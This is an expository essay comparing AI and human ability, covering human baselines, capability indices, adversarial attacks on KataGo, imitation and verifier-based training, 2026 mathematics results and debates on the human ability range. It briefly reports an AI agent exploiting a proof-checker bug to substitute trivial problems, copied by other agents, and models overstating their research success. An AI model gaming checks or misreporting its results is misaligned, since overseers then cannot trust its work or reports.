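Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to use everyone alive as the reference population. They start with questions that people have already answered, such as those in the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and the public ICAR reasoning tests. They give a language model each question, the share of test-takers who got it right and a description of those test-takers, and ask it what share of the world's population would succeed. The model has to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

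They then convert the estimated share p into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A question that half the world can answer is at 0.3, so the median human is near the bottom of the scale.

The base differed between abilities. A separate procedure uses only the text of each question to rate how much it demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. Romero and colleagues compared these ratings with the estimated success rates and found a base of about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge. Going up two levels therefore reduces the number of people who succeed by a factor of nearly 300 for attention, but only about 26 for knowledge. An AI rated at the same level for both would be much more exceptional in attention. After the correction, current AI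 stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

The method depends on how well language models can estimate success rates for people who never took the test. The researchers tested this by giving the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and having them predict the result for all test-takers. On ICAR the predictions were typically off by 3 or 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment made the estimates worse. TIMSS spans many countries, so it is closer than ICAR to the real problem of estimating success rates for the whole world. Even a perfect result would only have confirmed predictions about people who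 took the tests. Nobody has observed success rates for the world as a whole, so the levels are promising as a common unit but weak evidence about where the median person on Earth stands.

### How reliable human baselines are

A well-chosen population is of little use if researchers measure it badly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 for *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to robustly measure the difference between people and AI, even though claims of "super-human" performance often rely on them. According to a summary by Romero and colleagues, many samples were small or chosen for convenience, people and models sometimes faced different sets of questions, and reports left out the uncertainty.

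Benchmarks also often omit basic details about human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of these stated how long people had to answer. People may miss things in two seconds that they would find in a minute, so a human score is hard to interpret unless the time limit is stated.

Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which compares AI with people on a range of tests, sets the human score at 100% for household robot tasks and simulated office work because people do these tasks routinely. A real sample of people would make mistakes, so this overstates the human lead. Its baseline for diagnosing difficult medical cases probably understates human ability, because it comes from general physicians who could not search for information.

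ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, shows how these problems can make it unclear when an AI has passed the median human. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that AI overtook people on the puzzles, and that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of them at $1.90 each, while the human participants earned $5 per puzzle plus a fee for showing up. According to the post, the puzzles' website gives average human performance as 60% but doesn't make clear which puzzles this covers. A panel of people together solved practically all of them. A model that scored 80% would therefore pass the average person but fail the any-mix test, and measuring its lead over the average would require knowing which puzzles the people had seen.

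### An index with four kinds of ability

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a single scale. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models had passed average humans, then skilled generalists, then domain experts. But one scale can't represent both people and models properly, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and very badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

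A follow-up from late August 2026 therefore uses four scales. Every model and every human group has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a weight λ for each ability, and a floor g for the score that guessing would produce. In essence, the expected score is:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. On an exam with four options per question, g is 0.25, and a test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty scores 62.5%. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong ability can compensate for a weak one, as in the average test. The builders also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

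Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The builders fixed this by assuming that experts are at least as good at everything as skilled generalists, who are at least as good at everything as average people, and that each new model in a family is usually better than the last. The runs then produced the same four abilities, which the builders named after the benchmarks that best define them.

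| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks, such as programming projects | About level with skilled generalists |
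| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Unknown, since no leading model has taken the tests that define it |

AI's lead in science is less impressive than it looks. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and chemists with PhDs scored 43%. But the test covers the whole field and rewards broad recall, so the scores are weak evidence of who would do better research.

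Six of the ten runs gave these positions for the human groups. The other four fit the scores equally well but gave different positions, with the best models still below the average human in fluid intelligence and close to passing every human group in agentic capabilities. The index therefore doesn't show whether AI had passed even the average human on abstract puzzles by August 2026. It also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and its ARC-AGI-3 result.

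More data about people would help most, because some of the human comparison groups are very small. The "average human" on one test of visual prediction is based on three volunteers. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the "skilled generalist" is one computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the "domain expert" is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

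### Where AI is still behind

Household work is the clearest example of something the median adult does better than any machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists it among the lasting human advantages, along with office tasks that an AI must complete on its own. Whether this keeps AI from passing the median human depends on which tasks count. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements, as does *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues include motor movements in the faculty they call generation. Imas and colleagues count coordination as another weakness of AI, because groups of AI agents often lose information when they pass work to one another.

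Such lists go out of date quickly. The same July 2026 chart puts ARC-AGI-2 on the human side, with an AI score of 4.9% from the year before. GPT-5.2 had already scored more than ten times that.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the unevenness to AI improving fastest where training data is plentiful and there is a clear way to measure success. Text and images record what people did but omit most of the thinking that led to it, so models learn some mental abilities poorly. The rapid gains on abstract puzzles fit this account, since developers had a well-known score to aim for. These gains also suggest that many of the remaining weaknesses could disappear once someone builds a good test for them.

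AI ability is uneven within tasks as well as between them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Such a model may be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users can't tell which answers to check.

### Average and worst-case performance

Human baselines nearly always measure average performance. A system's worst-case performance, meaning how well it does on the inputs it handles worst, can be very different, as in the board game Go.

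KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human champion. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The most successful attack got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole ring. This attack could still win when KataGo ran ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

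KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A newly trained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from that attacker as well, another attacker, which built a larger ring, won 56% against a 2024 version that was searching much more deeply. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the training helped, but it didn't remove the weakness.

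Finding these attacks required training a program specifically against KataGo. An ordinary opponent would be very unlikely to stumble on one, so KataGo's record against people remains a fair measure of how it plays in normal games. This kind of weakness matters more when someone has a reason to look for it, as with an AI that screens for fraud or defends a computer network.

KataGo's weakness to ring attacks also complicates the every-task test, because the result depends on how tasks are divided. KataGo beats every human if playing Go counts as one task, but it may well be below the median player if escaping a ring attack counts as a separate task, since people handle the same positions easily.

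## Whether human level is a natural stopping point for machines

Machines could in principle improve until they perform about as well as people and then stop. The usual argument that they won't has three premises:

1. Evolution shaped human ability under limits such as the brain's energy supply, the size of the skull and the length of a life.
2. Those limits do not apply to machines.
3. In most tasks, nothing about the task itself makes the human level special.

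There is therefore no reason for progress to stop at human level in particular. This argument doesn't rule out machines stopping well below or well above that level for some unrelated reason.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's versions

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will exist within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step depends on there being no "defeater", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

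The step from AI to AI+ rules out a stop at human level. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people will probably be able to improve whatever method first produces AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. By contrast, having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine the process to get a genius each time. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar problem, because making the copy more accurate only makes it more like the original.

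Chalmers considers three reasons machines might not surpass humans and finds none of them very plausible. Humans might already be near the top of what is possible, there might be no gradual route from minds like ours to better ones, or humans might be able to build minds as capable as their own but no better. He says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound recently, and minds can vary in so many ways that at least one of them probably leads to improvement.

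These replies argue that stopping at human level would be a coincidence, which makes it improbable but not impossible. They give much weaker support to the last step, to AI++, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If a 10% improvement led to a 5% improvement and then to 2.5%, machines would pass the best human and then level off.

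Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, gives another reason to think that humans are far below the highest possible intelligence. Intelligence rose slowly among our ancestors until one species could start a technological civilisation, and civilisation has since developed much faster than brains evolve. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started one. If Bostrom is right, human level is roughly the minimum needed to build computers, which is no reason to expect computers to stop there.

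### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is mostly right. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and people spend around two decades learning before they can do skilled work. But evolution alone did not set the level of human ability. Genewein and colleagues point out that education, textbooks and tools keep raising it. They add that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every scientific text of his time. This correction helps the argument, because machines are even less likely to stop at human level if that level keeps rising.

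The second premise needs more care because machines have limits too. They need electricity, chips and money, and research tends to get harder as a field matures. But a shortage of electricity could stop progress at any level of ability, and stopping at ours would be a coincidence. The exceptions are limits that come from people. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence, including three of this kind: developers may run out of human-written data, models may be confined to the concepts in that data, and people may be unable to judge work that is better than their own.

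The third premise has exceptions too. Nothing can surpass a good human player at noughts and crosses, for example, and if the task is to sound like an ordinary person, an ordinary person already does it perfectly. But in tasks such as proving theorems or designing drugs, success does not depend on what people can do.

So the argument works well against the idea that human level is special in itself, but less well against the idea that machines will stop there because they learned from people.

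### How imitation could impose a human limit

Language models start by learning from human text, and there is a simple argument that this should hold them to a human standard:

1. Developers train the model to predict the next word in text that people wrote.
2. A perfect predictor gives each possible continuation the same probability that people give it.
3. If the model writes by sampling from those probabilities, it makes good choices and mistakes as often as people do.
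4. Its average performance is therefore the average performance of the people it learned from, which cannot be higher than that of the best of them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose k experts each have their own habits, written f₁ to f_k, where f(y|x) is the probability of giving answer y in situation x. If all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator learns the average:

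f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

The imitator's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards. If three chess players find the best move in some position 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, the imitator finds it 50% of the time, more often than the weakest player but less often than the strongest.

Even if this limit held, it would be close to the best people who write about each subject, rather than at the median human. A model that continues a mathematics paper is imitating mathematicians, and most adults could not write such a paper. Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. A chemist can copy a melting point from an instrument, but a model has to predict the number without one.

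### Averaging out mistakes

The proof assumes that the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. The model does this when a setting called temperature is 1, but when the temperature is near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer.

In the chess example, the best move has a probability of 50%. If the players' mistakes are scattered over many different moves, the best move is also the most common one, so a model at low temperature plays it every time and beats all three players. This works like a vote among the players, which removes only the mistakes that people make independently. If most players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common move, and the model plays it every time.

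Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received games as text, with no board or statement of the rules. The researchers then rated the models on 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

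| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's approximate rating at low temperature | Better than every player it learned from? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | No clear gain over 1500 | No |

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the models were avoiding occasional blunders. To explain the third result, the researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who does. The moves in the third dataset were also less varied, so voting had less to correct.

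Averaging can therefore make a model better than its teachers, but in this experiment the gains stopped at a level a keen amateur can reach. Zhang and colleagues say the experiment is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Combining specialists is another way for a model to surpass the people it learns from. If one expert knows medicine and another knows law, a model that learns from both can be better overall than either. It might well beat every individual on the average test, but it would still only equal the best doctor at medicine.

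### Learning from results

In self-play, a program learns from games against itself instead of from human examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search looks ahead from the suggested moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and its training adjusts the network to suggest the better move straight away and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero became much stronger than any human this way.

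This worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. Most tasks have no such rule, but some have answers that a computer can check. It can run a program's tests, for example, and software such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Developers use these checks to train language models. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. The checker identifies that success, and training makes similar attempts more likely, until the model solves such problems regularly and can start on harder ones. Although the model first learns from human text, the checker determines its score in this later training.

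This kind of training is now a large part of how developers build models. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often rely on artificial tasks with a built-in score, have started to use as much computing power as the initial training on text, or more.

The checker is essential because models that train on their own unfiltered output tend to stop improving or get worse. Models can also exploit a faulty checker. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick.

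Training of this kind also needs the model to succeed occasionally. If a problem requires an idea that the model wouldn't produce in a million attempts, the checker has nothing to reward.

### The abstraction barrier

Machines may also face a deeper human limit, which is their dependence on concepts people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, who worked on their report. Models learn concepts such as force and causality from text in which people have already turned the world into symbols. They can recombine those concepts very quickly, but they may have no way to form new ones from raw observation. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot do this, and that only an agent with experience of the world can connect symbols to physical reality.

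The report illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model given only the knowledge available before Newton would probably fail to discover electromagnetism, but so would any person alive then. The discovery took more than two centuries, many scientists and a great many experiments. If a scholar locked in a library in 1650 had failed to make it, nobody would blame a lack of capacity for new concepts. The thought experiment is a harsh test because it compares one model without a laboratory to a whole civilisation with many, so a failure would not show that the model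 had stopped at the level of an individual human.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test. He asks whether an AI with the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Einstein did, so a failure would show that the best human could do something the machine could not. In 2025 Hassabis said the answer was clearly no. But nearly everyone who has ever lived would also fail this test, so a machine that passed would be at the very top of the human range.

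Genewein and colleagues do not treat the barrier as established. They say it might keep individual AI systems near human level, but that large groups of these systems could still far exceed that level.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test whether machines stop at human level, because a machine can't copy a proof that no human has found. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave can be very sharply focused only for brief moments. As the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the AI proof covers every dimension. The AI proof uses a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed. OpenAI had a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October and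 a version checked in Lean the next day.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, covers a second result from the same announcement, a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns a basic problem in logic, determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given formula. It holds that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had believed this for nearly 30 years.

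That second result is especially hard to explain as imitation. Nearly all experts mistakenly thought the hypothesis was true, and voting makes shared mistakes worse, so averaging their opinions would have given the wrong answer.

Other results relied more on human ideas. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Mathematicians have searched for high-rank curves for decades. Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28 in 2006, and the record had risen only to 29 by 2024. AI-assisted searches reached 30 and 31 in August 2026 and later 32, after going through roughly 10^19 curves. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The mathematicians interviewed for the column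 saw no sign that anyone, human or machine, had the new idea needed to settle whether rank has an upper limit.

In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) discusses a solution that OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours, and asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this dependence doesn't show that machines are limited to human level.

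The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas, and creating a new field. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements so far mostly belong to the first two kinds. The auxiliary equation fits this description, since it was new but belonged to an established branch of mathematics. The autumn results therefore refute the claim that models trained on human text can only find what people have found. They don't show whether models can create a new field, which very few people have ever done.

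### Epoch AI's test of research invention

A test from the same month gave a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen it, so they could not recall it.

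The models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models also overstated their success.

The company Prime Intellect found something similar when it ran AI agents on a research task without internet access. Some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled existing ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a lack of creativity and judgement as current limits, and raises the question of how quickly better training could overcome them.

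These results are evidence that machines are weak at inventing methods, but not that there is a barrier at human level. Epoch AI compared the machines with a successful method that specialists had published, and most research ideas, even those of specialists, never get that far. The median adult would have scored zero. The test also used only one human method, and a different one might have given a very different percentage.

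Feedback probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics. A proof checker definitively shows whether each attempt succeeds, usually with little computation. Testing a new training method requires slow, expensive and noisy experiments, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn which of its ideas are good. If this explanation is correct, AI should pass people first where answers are easy to check and later elsewhere, with no single level at which it stops.

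### A barrier or a slowdown

A barrier is a level that a method cannot pass, however much effort goes into it. A slowdown means that each further step takes more effort. Computer chips are an example of a slowdown. They have kept improving, but according to a 2020 estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, maintaining the historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

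There are good reasons to expect AI progress to slow somewhat around the human level. Developers have many examples to copy and many people who can judge answers up to that level, but beyond it the examples run out and the graders become less reliable. New scientific ideas also have to be tested in the physical world, which takes time because chemical reactions and living things proceed at their own pace. Genewein and colleagues warn that if AI must form new concepts through experiments, its progress could be held to the pace of empirical science. They present this as part of the abstraction barrier, but it would slow progress rather than stop it.

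If there were a barrier at human level, models should improve more slowly as they approached the performance of skilled people. There is little sign of this so far in the skills that AI research needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at these skills. It adds that the skills are becoming harder to measure, which would also make a slowdown harder to spot.

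### The point where machines can replace workers

Human level may still be special for its economic effects. A system that does 90% of a job still needs a person for the rest, while one that does all of it can replace the person. A small improvement just below human level can therefore matter more than a large one earlier on.

The relevant standard for replacing a worker is the person who would otherwise do the job, who may be far better at it than the median adult. None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Replacement also depends on price. A company might replace a worker with a slightly worse system that costs a fiftieth as much, or keep the worker if a better system is too expensive. The point at which AI replaces workers therefore differs between jobs and can shift even if AI's abilities stay the same.

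Reaching human level could weaken the incentive to go further in some jobs. Once a machine books appointments as reliably as a good receptionist, few customers will pay for one that does it better. But in cyber-defence or drug research, outperforming competitors is valuable at any level of ability. And if AI replaces AI researchers, reaching human level could speed up AI progress.

People could also decide to stop at human level. Mass replacement of workers would make the effects of AI much more visible, and Genewein and colleagues list regulation and public backlash among the possible bottlenecks. But competition between countries and companies pushes them to keep going. Chalmers thought a lack of will to continue, or active prevention, was more likely to stop the rise to superintelligence than any limit on intelligence.

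## The argument that all humans sit close together

Machines that surpass humans must first pass through the range of human ability, from the weakest ordinary performance to the best. One influential argument is that this range must be very narrow, because the least able person and the most brilliant one have almost the same brain.

### Yudkowsky's diagram

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made this argument in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. He observed that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The two humans almost touch, and the line continues far to the right.

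As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky called "engine tweaks", but both men's brains differ far more from a chimpanzee's. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either.

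When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him it seemed wrong and Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had always reserved that end of the line for things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He also relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that some academics seem to picture a different line, with evenly spaced points for a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein.

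The two men may have been thinking of different quantities. Yudkowsky wrote that the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny "in the space of brain designs", which is a claim about how brains are built. But he called his line a scale of intelligence, and most people would judge intelligence by what someone can do. If the line shows achievements in physics, Hofstadter was right to want Einstein far from almost everyone.

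Yudkowsky admitted that his planet-sized computers came from science fiction, and that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His more serious reason for thinking that intelligence can go far above Einstein's was that the human brain is badly suited to science, because evolution adapted people to hunt deer and argue over the meat. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This may show that there is a lot of room above Einstein, but it doesn't show that humans are close together on the scale of intelligence.

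### The premises

The full argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. All human brains share one design.
2. A chimpanzee's brain differs from a human brain far more than human brains differ from one another.
3. Design distance, meaning how much two minds differ in construction, tracks the distance between them in ability.
4. The village idiot and Einstein are therefore neighbours on the scale of ability.
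5. An AI that reaches the village idiot's level will therefore reach Einstein's soon afterwards.

The essay stops at the fourth step, but other writers have stated the fifth. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander did so in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

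Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises, but they concern only anatomy. The third premise has to link anatomy to ability, and it is false of many machines. A laptop with one broken connector is almost identical to a working laptop but may not switch on. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one share almost no parts, yet they give the same answers. The premise also fails for human bodies. AI Impacts points out that runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, but the worst runners are far worse than the best.

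Things that are built similarly perform similarly only if small differences in how they are built have small effects. Researchers would have to measure how much people's performance differs to find out whether this is true of brains, and those measurements would make the anatomical evidence unnecessary.

The step from the fourth line to the fifth needs the further assumption that engineers can close a small gap in ability quickly. Katja Grace, who wrote the best-known reply to the argument, rejects both this assumption and the third premise.

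### Broken parts

Grace argues that the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in ability even though they share a design. The size of the differences depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection acts against them.

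A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose each child acquires one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and selection removes 1% of all such mutations in each generation. The average number per person will settle at 100, where the one mutation lost per generation balances the one gained. Some people carry more than others by chance, and nearly everyone has between 70 and 130. A person with 70 performs about 1.8 times as well as a person with 130 if each mutation lowers performance by 1%, and about 6 times as well if each lowers it by 3%. The calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so we can infer little about that difficulty from the spread in human ability.

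Grace illustrates the point with a yard of rocket cars that all look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. An inventor whose home-made car is slightly slower than the slowest rocket car would be wrong to expect to catch up with the fastest very soon. The slowest rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, but the home-made car has no rocket engine, and getting from the first cars to rocket cars took about two centuries. In the same way, an AI could perform as well as a severely impaired person without containing most of what a healthy brain contains.

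Grace's most extreme example is a dead person. A dead brain can closely resemble a living one, and machines passed the "dead-human level" long ago without then quickly surpassing living people. A reader objected that the two brains differ in the most important respect, the movement of electrical impulses. Grace agreed that they differ in an important way, and said her point was that intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways, even if their structures look alike.

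Her reply also suggests that two of the gaps on Yudkowsky's line have different causes. The gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human presumably comes from improvements to the design, while the gap between the best human and everyone else may come mostly from faults in individual copies of that design. The first gap need not be larger than the second.

The mutation reply shows only that similar anatomy is no evidence of a narrow human range, not that the range is wide. AI Impacts adds that better knowledge of why people differ could support firmer conclusions. For example, if spending more energy on thinking made people much cleverer, that would suggest that simply making an AI bigger would improve it a great deal.

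Mutations also don't easily explain why a person's talents can be so uneven. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) considers faults that affect the whole brain, such as less efficient neurons or poorer connections between them. These should make a person worse at nearly everything, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and hopeless at mathematics. The post treats this as an unsolved puzzle. A mutation that damaged only one part of the system could produce this pattern, but it would then be hard to explain why scores on different mental tests correlate so strongly. Both kinds of fault may be common.

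Grace's case against a fast crossing has held up less well than her case against the third premise. In 2015, the reader who objected to the dead-brain example also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. She replied that it would be strange if a field that had put in so much effort had a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it. The systems of that time weren't broken, but developers have since made great progress, much of it by training broadly similar designs with more data and computing power.

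### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that programs took decades to get from mediocre to championship play in several games. He then considered four explanations that might fit both the argument and the evidence.

He began with Grace's own theory, accepting that mutations could make people differ but arguing that this did not explain the main puzzle. The gap in ability between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein, so he could not see why computers would take so long to cross the second gap.

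Alexander then considered whether the brain might be specialised hardware that most people cannot direct towards chess. The brain does complicated calculations when someone catches a ball, but most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs the game Minecraft. To get a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it will manage only a few operations per second however fast the computer is. Weak chess players might be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters, who often describe simply seeing patterns on the board, have more direct access. On this theory, the human range is wide for chess and arithmetic but should be narrow for anything the brain evolved to do.

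Driving seemed to him a counterexample. It mostly involves recognising objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars had apparently been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

The third possibility was that nothing really stays at human level for long. A self-driving car might have far better reflexes than any person but cope far worse with ice or animals on the road, so that its average performance happens to fall within the human range. Alexander thought this was true, but still found it surprising that the average fell there so often. One of his readers suggested that people only compare humans with computers in fields where both have a chance, so nobody organises contests in compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. If so, Alexander's examples are an unrepresentative sample.

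His last theory was that the human range really is enormous, because humans are so far above other animals that someone much less able than Einstein can still be well above a chimpanzee. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, an AI project that took five years to reach chimpanzee level would take another 45 to reach Einstein's.

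Those scores are invented, and the real measurements he found are ambiguous. The encephalisation quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if you subtract the scores (5 against 2), but smaller if you divide them (threefold against fivefold). Alexander could not decide which comparison was right.

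Brain volume provides some evidence that the human range is wide. In one sample of 46 men, it ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The men's brains differed by up to 450 cubic centimetres, compared with a gap of 550 between the smallest of them and the largest chimpanzee brain. But volume is a crude guide to intelligence, as Alexander acknowledged, and most harmful mutations probably make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

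He also used whales as an analogy, saying that a bacterium and an elephant differ less in size than two subspecies of blue whale. This is true of the difference in tonnes, but the ratio of an elephant's size to a bacterium's is far larger than the ratio between the two whales.

If the last theory is correct, AI could take a long time to cross the human range in areas such as common sense and scientific planning. But the theory also worried Alexander, because it would mean that evolution produced an immense increase in intelligence in a short time. That suggests intelligence is easy to scale up once a certain kind of mind exists. He compared this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He was not confident in the theory, but had trouble thinking of another.

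### Tasks that only a genius can do

*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* claims that the median human could not have invented general relativity. Using this as evidence for a wide range of human ability is circular, because the post selected the task for being at the very top of that range. A high-jump bar set at the world record stops everyone except the record holder, including an athlete who can jump one centimetre less. Likewise, open problems in mathematics would still be beyond nearly everyone if the best mathematician were only slightly better than the rest.

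A fairer test would use a broad activity, such as mathematical research of any quality, instead of a record. Most adults would still contribute nothing. This evidence is less circular, but it mainly shows that the minimum ability needed for research falls within the human range. At that minimum, a small gain in ability turns no results into some, and the ratio between the two is infinite.

Likewise, when a machine solves a problem that no mathematician could solve, the solution alone doesn't show whether the machine is slightly or enormously better than the best mathematicians.

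### Wechsler's ratios

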